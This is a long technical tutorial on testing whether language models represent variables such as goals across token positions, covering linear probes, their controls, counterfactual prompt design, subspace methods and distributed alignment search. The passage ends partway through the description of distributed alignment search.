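# Testing whether language models represent variables across token positions with subspace methods

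## What it means for a variable to be spread across positions

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer before making a prediction. To predict well, it needs some record of whatever in the text bears on the next token, such as who is speaking, where a character is, or what someone is trying to achieve. Subspace methods are techniques for finding that record. A researcher picks a few directions in the space of possible vectors, checks whether a given fact shows up along them, and then changes the vectors along those directions to see whether the model's output changes to match. These methods are part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks.

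The simplest test for a variable examines the vector of a single token. This works well when the model stores the variable there. But a variable such as a goal may be spread across twenty tokens, and the test can then mislead. It may detect the variable in a vector that doesn't affect the output, or fail to detect it in any single vector even though the model uses it.

### A grid of vectors

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, draw a transformer as a row of columns, one per token, each a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. A token's position is its place in the text, and each position has its own vector at every layer. If a text has T tokens and each vector has d numbers, the vectors at one layer form a d × T array, in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.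 An activation is the value that an internal vector takes while the model processes a particular text.

Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does two things to the vectors h:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Both steps add to what is already there. The running vector at one position, from the bottom of its column to the top, is that position's residual stream, a view that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Only attention brings in other positions. Its output at position i is, in essence, a weighted sum

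a_i = Σ α_ij v_j, over all j ≤ i,

where v_j is a linear readout of the vector at position j and the weights α_ij depend on how well the vectors at i and j match. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different readouts and different weights.

The condition j ≤ i matters because later positions can draw on earlier ones, but not the reverse. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) states formally that the model's output at position i depends only on tokens 1 to i. In "Anna gave the keys to Ben", the vector at "Anna" may reflect a guess about who comes next, but it cannot depend on the token "Ben".

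Depth also limits what a head can read from earlier positions. A head in layer 5 can use only what those positions had computed by the end of layer 4. If an earlier position computes some fact in layer 10, the head in layer 5 can't use it, and the later position may have to compute the fact again. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this duplication as a counterintuitive result of the design. It is one reason to expect the same information at more than one position.

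Information moved from one position to another also stays at the new position. Jurafsky and Martin give the half-sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", where "it" could still refer to either noun. The vector at "it" draws on the vectors at "chicken" and "road", and so carries information about both. Elhage and colleagues think that the residual stream at a position often has whole subspaces devoted to information about other tokens.

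### Variables, subspaces and projections

A variable is a quantity that can take different values in different texts and that the model may track, such as the agent's location or the goal. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a variable by its set of possible values, so it is not tied to any particular word. For example, "She headed for the harbour" and "The harbour was where she was going" give the variable "destination" the same value.

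A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions in activation space, and its rank is the number of independent directions. Two dimensions are enough to show the idea. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a toy network that takes two inputs p and q, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden vector is the pair (p, q) turned by 20 degrees:

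h = p · (0.94, 0.34) + q · (−0.34, 0.94)

The network adds the two numbers in h and outputs "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8. Both numbers change when p changes, so p is not stored in either one alone. Instead, p is represented along the direction u = (0.94, 0.34). When p = q = 1, for example, h is (0.60, 1.28), and its dot product with u is 1, the value of p. The projection of h onto u is the part of h that lies along u, which here is (0.94, 0.34).

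In a run with p = 0 and q = 1, h = (−0.34, 0.94). We can try to give this run the other run's value of p by copying part of the other run's h. Copying the first number gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, and the output stays "false". Copying the projection onto u gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, and the output changes to "true", which is correct when both inputs are 1.

For a higher rank k, the columns of a matrix U are k perpendicular unit vectors, and the projection is P h, with P = U U^T. According to Elhage and colleagues, d runs from hundreds to tens of thousands in real models, while a single attention head often works within 64 or 128 dimensions, so there is room for many subspaces that do not interfere with one another. This description assumes that a given variable occupies a flat subspace. Barez and colleagues leave open what form such features take, and mention curved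 surfaces as well as straight directions.

### Three senses of "distributed"

In the toy network, p is distributed over the coordinates of one vector. This is the oldest sense of "distributed" in neural network research, and the one meant in the name of distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the relevant subspace by gradient descent. A successful search at one position therefore doesn't show whether other positions also hold the variable.

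A variable is distributed across positions when the vectors of several tokens hold it, either as copies or as parts that must be combined. This is independent of how many coordinates the variable uses within each vector. A variable may use every coordinate at one token and be absent elsewhere, or use a single coordinate at each of twenty tokens. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the axes of the residual stream and adjust the weight matrices to fit without changing the model's behaviour. How widely a variable spreads over coordinates therefore depends partly on the choice of axes, but rotating them doesn't move information from one token to another, because the token positions come from the text.

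"Spread" can also refer to layers. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, which a model may encode in a complex way over several layers and components, so finding one direction that controls it does not capture the whole representation. Some spread over layers is trivial. Layers add to the residual stream, so whatever one layer writes persists until another removes it, and a probe will find the same information at the same token in successive layers. A claim about positions also needs to specify a layer, because a variable that attention moves from token 5 to token 12 halfway through the model is spread differently before that point than after it.

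### Four patterns and their signatures

At a given layer, a variable can relate to positions in four basic ways. One position may hold it. Several positions may each hold a complete copy. Several positions may each hold a part, and the parts add up to the variable. For example, in "two steps east, three steps north, one step west", each phrase contributes one part of the walker's location. Or the variable may exist only in the relation between positions, so that each vector alone is compatible with every value. An example is whether two names in a text are the same, provided no position yet encodes the result of comparing them.

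In principle, two basic tests can tell these apart. The first is a single-position probe, a small classifier trained to predict the variable from the activation at one position. The second is a single-position swap, an interchange intervention that runs the model on one prompt (the base) but replaces the activation at one position with the matching activation from another prompt (the source), in which the variable has a different value. A joint intervention swaps activations at several positions at once.

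| Pattern | Probe at one position | Swap at one position | Joint swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position holds it | Succeeds there, fails elsewhere | Output follows the source if the swap hits that position | No better than the single swap |
| Copies at several positions | Succeeds at each of them | Little or no change, unless later layers use only that copy | Output follows the source |
| Parts that add up | Better than chance, short of complete | Output shifts by that part's share | Output follows the source |
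| Relation only | Chance | Output depends on the new mixture of source and base | Output follows the source |

Every swap in the table has to be made at the right layer. Once the model has copied the needed information to later positions, changing the original position has no effect, however much of the variable it still holds.

Factual recall comes close to the first row. *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2025) scored activations for how strongly they carried the subject of a fact, the relation, and the answer. Subject information was almost entirely at the subject's tokens and relation information at the relation's tokens, regardless of which came first in the prompt. Answer information was at the last token, which is less surprising because the model makes its prediction from there.

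Probe and swap results differ most visibly in the row for copies. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, gave Llama-3.2-3B prompts with five worked examples of a task, such as capitalising or repeating a word, followed by a new word. At the last token of the examples, a probe identified the task with 100 per cent accuracy. Replacing the activation there with the average from another task transferred that other task in 0 per cent of cases at all 28 layers. Blanking out the activation at layer 14 did no harm either. Replacing the activations at all the example tokens together, at layer 8, produced up to 96 per cent transfer. Replacing only those at the answer tokens produced 94 per cent, while replacing only those at the input tokens produced none.

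That is nearly the textbook signature, but the figure of 96 per cent comes from one favourable pair of tasks. The mean over all 56 pairs was 16.7 per cent, and 40 of them stayed below 10. The probe's perfect accuracy may also be weak evidence, because a word in capitals and a number look different, and a classifier at an answer token may need little more than that difference. The successful cases seem to have transferred the format of the answer, since adding a full stop to the capitalised word was enough to bring transfer to zero. The results also don't fully rule out separate contributions that add up across positions. Replacing one to three positions had no effect, replacing ten gave 10 per cent transfer, and replacing all of them gave about 90. This could happen if intact copies outweighed the altered ones, or if many small contributions had to cross a threshold before the output changed.

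The best-known case for relations is binding, which is how a model keeps track of which attribute goes with which entity. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used short texts saying, for instance, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They found that LLaMA-30B adds matching labels to the vectors that represent a name and its country. The country can be read from the vector at "France" alone, but the fact that Alice lives there is represented only by the match between the labels at "Alice" and "France".

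Exchanging the labels of the two countries reversed the model's answers, and accuracy fell from about 0.99 to between 0 and 0.03. Exchanging the labels of the two names did the same. Exchanging both restored accuracy to 0.97 or more, because each name again matched its own country. Adding random vectors in place of the labels had almost no effect. So a swap at one position can strongly affect a variable that the position does not hold. When the replacement comes from a source prompt, the effect looks erratic. If the variable is whether two binary items agree, replacing one item with the source's version produces the source's value only about half the time.

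Claims that a variable is encoded in the relation between positions can also be trivial. Before the first layer runs, every fact that follows from two separate words counts as encoded this way, because both words are in the text. Geiger and colleagues (2023) met a related problem inside a single representation. They found a subspace that seemed to hold whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", but closer inspection showed that it held the identities of the two words. A relational claim has content when an intervention shows that the model relies on a particular mark to make the match, as with the binding labels.

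### Why agents and goals are likely candidates

A story usually mentions its main character more than once, by name, pronoun or possessive, and the model may store information about the character at each mention. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) tested this on texts about beakers whose contents change. A beaker's state could be recovered from the tokens that mentioned it, while tokens about another beaker did barely better than a baseline without the language model. If the same holds for people, a character mentioned six times has at least six positions where the model may store information about them.

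Goals are harder to locate in a single word. A prompt may state a goal at the top and restate it at the end. A narrative may never state it, leaving the reader to infer it from several actions, such as putting on a coat, picking up the empty milk bottle and looking for the car keys. The next token often depends on a relation between agent and goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a grid maze in which the agent's square and the goal square are separate tokens, and the right move depends on both.

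Who is acting and with what goal also affects nearly every later token, so the information is useful at each later position. Because attention cannot reach forward, each of these positions must get the information from an earlier one. It then holds its own version, which positions after it can use. Copies are not inevitable, though. Attention can reach any earlier position in one step, so a model could retrieve the goal from the same token each time.

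## Setting up the test and probing one position first

Most of the work in such a test comes before the researcher examines the model's internals. The researcher has to define the variable and its values, specify how the output should depend on it, and write prompts that vary it independently of the features that usually accompany it. If the prompts don't do this, a probe can score well by detecting those features instead of the variable.

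### The variable and a small causal model

Consider a short text about a walker called Mara. It gives the direction of three places (the harbour lies north, the station east, the market west), says which of them she wants to reach, and breaks off at "so she turned". The variable is the goal G, with the values harbour, station and market. The map M pairs each place with a direction, and the next word should be

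O = M(G),

the direction that the map gives for the goal. This is a causal model: a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on the others. It lets us set G by hand, leave M alone, and work out what the output should become, even for combinations that no single prompt contains.

Causal models in published work are often this small. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses one for two-digit addition. The key variable is the carry, which is 1 when the ones digits add up to ten or more and 0 otherwise. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. If we replace that carry with the 0 from 30 + 47, the causal model returns 32. A language model that adds this way should also answer 32 when we replace only its representation of the carry with the one from 30 + 47.

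However, the causal model may be wrong. Mueller and colleagues' best subspace for the carry gave the predicted answer in 66 per cent of cases in Llama-3.1 8B, and the results in Gemma-2 2B were at chance. They suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that flat subspaces do not capture.

### Pairs of prompts

A counterfactual pair consists of a base prompt and a source prompt with a controlled difference in the variable. If the pair keeps the map and changes Mara's goal from the harbour to the station, the answer also changes from north to east, so a difference inside the model could reflect either the goal or the answer.

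Changing the map as well fixes this. Suppose the base prompt puts the harbour north and the station east, and Mara wants the harbour, so the answer is north. The source prompt puts the harbour south and the station west, and she wants the station, so the answer is west. The causal model now predicts a different word for each thing a swap might move from the source run into the base run.

| What the swap moves | Predicted output |
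|---|---|
| The goal (station) | East |
| The finished answer | West |
| Neither | North |

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) built the stories in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* on the same principle. Two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The source story reverses the order of the characters and uses different drinks. In one example, the base answer is coffee and the source answer is tea. If the swapped activation holds the drink itself, the output should become tea. If it holds a pointer to the first or second drink in the story, the output should become beer, which is the right answer to neither prompt and so could not be a copied answer.

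The goal can also correlate with features of the text other than the answer. If a text names only the goal, a probe can identify it just by detecting which place is named, so every text should name all three places, in random order. If the goal is always the last place in the text, a probe may learn to pick the most recently named place, so some texts should mention another place after the goal ("She had been at the market the day before"). Mueller and colleagues do something similar with digits. The sums 17 + 75 and 11 + 71 have the same tens digits, but only 17 + 75 has a carry.

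Some variables that correlate with the target are easy to overlook. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a language model represents the option it does not choose. In one experiment, the target could be worked out by elimination from the chosen option, so a probe could succeed even if the model kept no record of the unchosen one. Sion then built pairs of prompts in which the choice stayed the same and only the continuation of the unchosen options changed. A decoder that uses only what stays the same must give the same answer for both prompts, and because the right answers differ, it can be right at most half the time. The probe reached 52.1 per cent, which was not clearly better (p = 0.18).

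When prompts are scored in pairs, a guesser who tends to give opposite answers to the two prompts can get both right up to half the time, not just the quarter one might assume. Sion found this in simulations before running the experiment and switched to scoring each prompt separately.

### Which prompts to keep and which to hold out

If the model answers a prompt wrongly, we don't know which value of the variable it was using. For example, the place in the text may be "station", but the model may have confused it with another place. Mueller and colleagues therefore drop every example in which the model gets the base prompt or any of its counterfactuals wrong, and Prakash and colleagues use 80 stories that the model answers correctly. This filter leaves no examples for weak models such as GPT-2 Small, which got none of the two-digit additions right, while Llama-3.1 8B got 95 per cent.

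The filter also limits any finding about a model's internals to the format in which the model succeeds. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave mazes to several commercial models. With instructions to reason step by step, Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 86 per cent of 5 × 5 mazes when the prompt listed the connected cells, but 34 per cent when the prompt drew the mazes as grids of characters. Claude-Haiku-4.5 solved almost none of the listed mazes with a plain prompt and 78 per cent with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning also complicates probing, because the model may write the variable's value into its own text, where a probe can detect it as a word. The values need balancing again after the filter, because a model may succeed more often with some values than others.

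The next step is to split the prompts into training and test sets. A random split puts the same names and phrasings in both sets, so a probe can do well by memorizing them. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set for one task, with names and objects absent from the training data. They also phrase each addition in six ways. For Mara, one might train on "She wants to reach the harbour" and test on "Her destination is the harbour".

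Holding out values is harder, because a classifier with three outputs cannot predict a fourth place. One option is to use several words for each value, such as "harbour", "port" and "docks", and keep "docks" for the test. Another is to predict a property that new values also have, such as whether the goal comes first, second or third on the map. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which studies what models represent about the letters in a word, likewise tests its probes on words left out of the probes' training data.

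*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested probes on sentences from the grammatical phenomenon they were trained on and on sentences from other phenomena. Accuracy within the training phenomenon was 14.0 per cent higher on average at the critical part of the sentence, and 6.64 per cent higher at its end. The probes did generalise, but a test that held out only individual sentences would have overstated how general the signal was.

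### Matching positions by role

Comparing activations across prompts requires knowing which token positions correspond. Token 12 may be "harbour" in one prompt and "the" in another. Matching positions by index works only if every prompt comes from the same template and has the same number of tokens. Otherwise, the match has to use each token's role in the prompt.

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) match positions across prompts with a schema, a list of labelled spans that every prompt in a dataset shares. In sentences about how long events lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both fill the span "subject", although "Black Plague" is longer. They also ranked the connections between components in GPT-2 Small by importance for a simple task. Without this matching, summing scores over all positions let positive and negative effects cancel, which changed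 17.1 per cent of the top one per cent of connections. Repeating the same ranking on different subsets of the data changed only 3.9 per cent.

When a span contains several tokens, the researcher still has to choose which vector to probe. *Character Information in Language Models* uses either the vector of a word's last token or the average over its tokens, and notes that other methods could recover more information. It is simpler to avoid the choice, as Mueller and colleagues do by using only names that form a single token in every model they test.

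In chat models, the fixed text around each message contains convenient positions to probe. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) uses the marker that closes the user's turn, the word that names the assistant's role, and the line break before the reply. Gemma-3 and Qwen-3 models use different tokens for some of these, but the tokens serve the same three roles. In Gemma, probes for the model's preferences performed almost equally well at all three positions, and visibly better than a probe on the average over the task's words. Arghal and colleagues probe similar tokens in their maze agent.

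Probing at the word that names the value provides poor evidence that a model tracks it. In "She wants to reach the harbour", a probe for the goal at "harbour" needs only to recognise the word. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier recovers a token's identity very well in the earliest layers and less well towards the middle of the network, so the probe would succeed before the model had done anything with the goal. Tracking the goal means carrying its value forward to positions where the current word no longer reveals it.

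A better position to probe is a later token that is the same in every prompt, such as "turned". Its vector starts out the same whatever Mara's goal is, so any information about the goal must have arrived through attention. Punctuation often works too. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), probes on a sentence's full stop recovered the sentence's subject, verb and object with high accuracy.

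### A linear probe and its controls

For an activation h with d numbers and a variable with K values, a linear probe computes

p = softmax(W h + b).

Here W is a K × d matrix, b is a list of K constants, and softmax turns the K scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to give high probability to the correct values, and leaves the language model unchanged. Each row of W is a direction in activation space, and each score is the dot product of h with one row, plus a constant. Because softmax depends only on differences between scores, a probe for Mara's three places uses at most a two-dimensional subspace of activation space.

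The usual next step is to train one probe for every combination of layer and role. Cheng and Zhang did this on a small scale. Their probes scored 100 per cent at the end of the worked examples. At the first token of the new query, they scored 62.5, 83.3 and 75.0 per cent at layers 4, 12 and 20 respectively. This suggests that information about the task moves from the examples to the query across the layers.

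The results of a sweep are easy to over-interpret. Thirty layers and eight roles make 240 probes, and the best of them will look good partly by luck, so it is safer to choose the layer on one set of prompts and report accuracy on another. Late positions also have an advantage because they can draw on more of the text. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) found that probe accuracy in a small model rose steadily from early to late positions, at every layer it tested and on four language tasks.

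*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) is a good example of a clean set-up. Each prompt places 20 objects in lettered boxes, and the probe reads the activation at a box's letter. One version predicts the box's position in the list (chance is 5 per cent), and another predicts which of 82 objects it contains (chance is about 1.2 per cent). Each object's position in the list is random, so neither label can be inferred from the other. The experimenters fixed the layer in advance, trained on 1,000 prompts, tested on another 1,000, and repeated everything eight times with new prompts.

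Even with good prompts, accuracy alone says little, and four controls help to interpret it.

The simplest check is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. Accuracy on the test prompts should fall to chance. If it doesn't, something is leaking from the training set into the test set.

Shuffling does not show whether the probe has learned the task by itself, and this is the problem that Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, set out to solve. They worked with ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, and trained probes to predict parts of speech. For comparison they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurred. Nothing in the language model could represent these tags, so a probe could learn them only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as

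selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large one can memorise almost anything. The third control is therefore probe size. If a small probe does as well as a large one, the accuracy more plausibly comes from the language model than from the probe. Dropout, a standard way of restraining networks by randomly switching off inputs during training, did not reliably help.

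Control tasks that give each word a random tag need adapting for tests across positions, because if every probe reads the activation at "turned", every example gets the same tag. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, argues that control tasks have no role where a probe cannot get the label by memorising words. That goes too far for most designs, because a probe can exploit things other than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random tags to positions instead of words. Its probes predict whether inserting an activation from a chain of reasoning into another run helps the model recover the right answer. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting an activation's original position. A further control shuffles the real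 labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The fourth control runs the same probe on the embedding layer, the vectors that enter the network before any attention. The probe will succeed at the word "harbour" and should fail at "turned". Hewitt and Liang found a milder version of this problem in ELMo, whose first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), probably because word identity is easier to read in the first layer.

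A further control is to remove the language model. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* probed the language model BART for the state of a text adventure, such as whether a chest is open and what it contains. The probe got every fact about an entity right in 95.2 per cent of cases, while a version without the language model was right in 81.8 per cent. The gap was wider for complete states, where every entity had to be correct, at 48.7 per cent against 1.77. In Sion's first experiment, the baseline did better than the probe. A baseline that used only the text and the model's choice got 19.5 per cent of pairs right, and the probe on the activations got 2.0 per cent.

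### A maze in a single token

A well-designed probe at one position can recover a surprising amount of information. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration in small transformers that only solve mazes. Each maze was written as a list of connected cells in random order, followed by the start, the target and the path between them, and every cell had its own token. The best model had about 9.6 million parameters in 12 layers and produced exactly the right path for 82.4 per cent of 6 × 6 mazes without loops.

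They probed the marker that opens the path, which is the last token before the model has to choose its route and is the same in every prompt. For every cell (x, y), every one of its four sides and every layer, they trained a separate direction p and predicted a wall whenever

h · p(x, y, side) > 0.5.

A 6 × 6 maze requires 144 such directions per layer. Accuracy was highest at layer 2, averaging over 90 per cent, and fell in later layers. So by layer 2, one vector encoded most of the maze, including parts far from the correct path.

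The probes recover most of the maze, although Ivanitskiy and colleagues write of reconstructing all of it. They point out that outer walls are always present, so the probes get those sides right without using the model's activations. In a 6 × 6 maze with all cells connected and no loops, 35 of the 60 inner borders are open. Drawing only the outer walls would therefore score about 65 per cent. An accuracy of 90 per cent is far better, but it still gets about seven inner borders wrong per maze.

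Probes have since done better on general-purpose models with a smaller map. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) probed the last prompt token for a grid of 25 cells, each free, blocked or not yet revealed. In Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, the probes got 96 to 98 per cent of cells right and recovered the whole map in 72 to 79 per cent of cases. Guessing the most common label for each cell got about 61 per cent of cells right and never recovered the whole map.

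Probing alone did not show whether the maze models used the information the probes decoded. Ivanitskiy and colleagues saw probe accuracy and maze-solving ability improve at the same times during training, which they called suggestive but incomplete evidence of a causal role. The evidence was weak because a smaller model of theirs, trained only on mazes without forks, had no clear linear code for the maze, and in a wider sweep some models solved mazes well without one.

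Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, added the missing intervention and found that the maze was represented in a different place. They used two larger models, of about 19 million parameters each, which solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of mazes. In the text, a semicolon follows each pair of connected cells. Attention heads in the first layer copy the identities of the two cells to that semicolon. Each semicolon therefore holds one connection, and the whole maze is spread over dozens of positions.

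To find the directions that encode each connection, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. At every semicolon, they then switched on the direction for a connection the maze did not have, and checked whether the model behaved as though the connection existed. In the model that solved 96.6 per cent of mazes, this worked in 35 per cent of cases.

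Adding connections worked better than removing them, partly because the removal test gave the same model longer inputs than it was trained on. Each maze had one more connection than those in training, and the model failed on these inputs even without an intervention.

Spies and colleagues also suggest why earlier attempts to steer maze models along probe directions failed. In the model that scored 96.6 per cent, each connection involved two directions, one specific to that connection and one common to all semicolons. A probe trained to detect the connection may blend the two, so steering along its direction would disturb both, even if the probe detects the connection well.

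### When the probe succeeds and when it fails

The probe on the path marker clearly succeeded, but it could not have shown whether the connections were also recorded at the semicolons. The two studies used different models, so we can't say that one model held the maze in both places, but the probe's accuracy is not evidence against that. Likewise, the perfect accuracy of Cheng and Zhang's probes at one token did not rule out representations elsewhere, and they could replace that token's activation without changing the task the model performed. Showing that a variable is represented at only one position requires evidence about all the others.

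That evidence can't consist of failed probes alone. *Character Information in Language Models* points out that when a linear probe fails at one position, the information may still be at another position, or at the same position in a nonlinear form. For example, Arghal and colleagues' linear probe identified 39.1 per cent of the cells in a maze, while a small nonlinear probe identified 75.7 per cent from the same activations. Too few training prompts can also make a probe fail. It helps to run a positive control, applying the same probe to something known to be present, such as the identity of a recent word. Sion's probes passed such checks, but Sion still declined to conclude that the model did not represent the unchosen option.

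A positive control can't help with a variable that exists only in the relation between two positions, such as a match between binding labels. To detect the match, a probe must take the vectors from both positions as input together.

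## Finding the subspace that carries the variable

The rows of a linear probe's matrix W are directions in activation space, but training selects them only for predicting the variable. Spies and colleagues' work on maze models suggests that a direction can predict a fact well and still be a poor choice for changing it. Other methods search for the subspace more directly. Each produces k perpendicular unit vectors, which form the columns of U and define the projection P = U U^T. The methods that use the least compute need only the average activation for each value of the variable. Those that use the most run the model on thousands of counterfactual pairs and learn U from the effect on its output.

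### Class means and discriminants

Suppose we have activations from one layer and one position for many prompts, and we know the value c of the variable in each prompt. Let μ_c be the mean activation over the prompts with value c. If there are only two values, the difference of class means gives the direction

u = (μ_1 − μ_0) / ‖μ_1 − μ_0‖.

This method takes no training, but the prompts have to be balanced because it relies on averaging to cancel everything else that varies between them. If the harbour prompts are longer on average than the station prompts, u will reflect length as well as the goal.

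With K values there are K means, and we can take their principal components, the directions along which the means spread out most. If μ is the average of the means, these are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of

B = Σ_c (μ_c − μ)(μ_c − μ)^T.

With K places, at most K − 1 eigenvalues are above zero, so three places give at most two directions. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) works on the individual activations instead. It needs no labels, but it finds the directions that vary most between prompts, which may be unrelated to the variable.

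Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also takes into account how far activations scatter around the mean of their own class. Let S be the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)^T over all prompts. LDA maximises the spread between classes relative to the scatter within them,

(w^T B w) / (w^T S w).

When the variable has two values, the solution is proportional to S^−1 (μ_1 − μ_0). When it has more, the solution consists of the leading eigenvectors of S^−1 B. If there are fewer prompts than dimensions, S has no inverse, so one usually adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to S. LDA directions are generally not perpendicular, so one has to orthogonalise them before using them as U.

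A small example shows how much these methods can disagree. Suppose Mara's goal is either the harbour or the station, and each activation has just two numbers. The goal adds (0, 1) for the harbour and (0, −1) for the station. Prompt length has a bigger effect, adding (4, 2) for a long prompt and (−4, −2) for a short one.

| Prompt | Activation | Score along (0.89, 0.47) | Score along (0, 1) | Score along (−1, 2) |
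|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour, long | (4, 3) | 4.9 | 3 | 2 |
| Harbour, short | (−4, −1) | −4.0 | −1 | 2 |
| Station, long | (4, 1) | 4.0 | 1 | −2 |
| Station, short | (−4, −3) | −4.9 | −3 | −2 |

The four activations average to zero, and their two coordinates have variances of 16 and 5 and a covariance of 8. The first principal component is the eigenvector (0.89, 0.47), which has the largest eigenvalue, 20.2. It accounts for 96 per cent of the total variance of 21 and sorts the prompts by length.

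The effects of long and short prompts cancel in the class means, which are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their difference points along (0, 1), the direction in which the goal changes the activation. Individual prompts still overlap along this direction because length also affects the second number. For example, a short harbour prompt scores lower than a long station prompt.

All the scatter within each class runs along (2, 1). LDA therefore picks the direction perpendicular to it, (−1, 2), along which length has no effect and the two goals separate perfectly. (Here S has no inverse, but with a small multiple of the identity added, the formula gives a direction very close to this one.)

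Which of the two directions matters depends on how the model's later layers read the activation. If they read it along (−1, 2), they get the goal without interference from length. If they read it along (0, 1), the result will sometimes mix up goal and length. We can't tell which direction they use from the activations alone, however many we collect.

### Directions that recur across layers and contexts

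Another approach looks for structure that stays the same when something irrelevant changes. Generalised canonical correlation analysis (GCCA) takes several sets of activations for the same items, listed in the same order, and finds a direction or group of directions in each set along which the items line up. If X_v is the centred matrix of activations in set v, with one row per item, GCCA solves

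minimise Σ_v ‖G − X_v W_v‖², subject to G^T G = I.

G has one row per item and r columns, and holds the shared representation. W_v maps set v onto it. The solution for G consists of the r leading eigenvectors of

Σ_v X_v (X_v^T X_v + λI)^−1 X_v^T,

where λ is a small constant for numerical stability. GCCA needs to know which rows belong together, but it doesn't need the values of the variable.

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied GCCA to a reverse dictionary task. The prompt gives several descriptions with their matching words, such as "dried grape" and "raisin", and then a new description whose word the model has to supply. The items are the words, from a database of 1,854 objects, and the sets are the last-token activations in different layers. In Llama-3.1 70B, this gave a subspace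 shared by layers 38 to 79.

They then fitted separate subspaces for prompts with different worked examples, and found that the subspaces became more alike as the number of examples grew from 1 to 24, with little change after that. To test whether the model used the subspace, they gave the model a prompt with the wrong description and restored only the part of the activation inside the subspace. Around layer 42, this recovered 98 per cent of the lost log-probability of the right word, far more than a random subspace of the same size did. They also took the difference between two words in one context, rotated it to fit a second context, and used it to push the model towards the other word there. The push was almost as strong as with a difference taken from the second context.

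However, the subspace has 1,180 dimensions, which is most of the 1,853 that centred activations for 1,854 words can span. The result shows that much of the information about the queried word persists in a stable arrangement through the later layers, but it doesn't isolate a particular variable, such as whether the object is alive. To find a narrower variable, one could match prompts across sets by their value of that variable and let everything else vary. The sets could also be token positions, which would test whether several positions hold the same information in different directions.

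### Learning the subspace from its effects

Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced by Geiger and colleagues, selects directions by how swapping activations along them between inputs changes the model's output. It requires a causal model, counterfactual input pairs, and a choice of layer, token position and subspace rank k.

1. Start with a random rotation R, a d × d matrix whose rows are perpendicular unit vectors. The first k rows, written as columns, are U.
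2. Run the model on the base and source prompts and record their activations, h_b and h_s, at the chosen layer and position.
3. Rotate both, replace the first k numbers of R h_b with those of R h_s, and rotate back.
4. Let the model continue from the altered activation, and compare its output with the output y* that the causal model predicts.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the loss, and repeat with new pairs. The weights of the language model do not change.

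The new activation and the loss are

h_new = h_b + U U^T (h_s − h_b)

L = − Σ log p(y* | base prompt, with h_new in place of h_b).

The loss is lower when the model answers "east" for the pair of prompts in which both Mara's goal and the map change. Swapping a subspace that carries the finished answer would produce "west", so gradient descent moves away from that subspace. Researchers usually score a subspace by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model's output matches the causal model's prediction.

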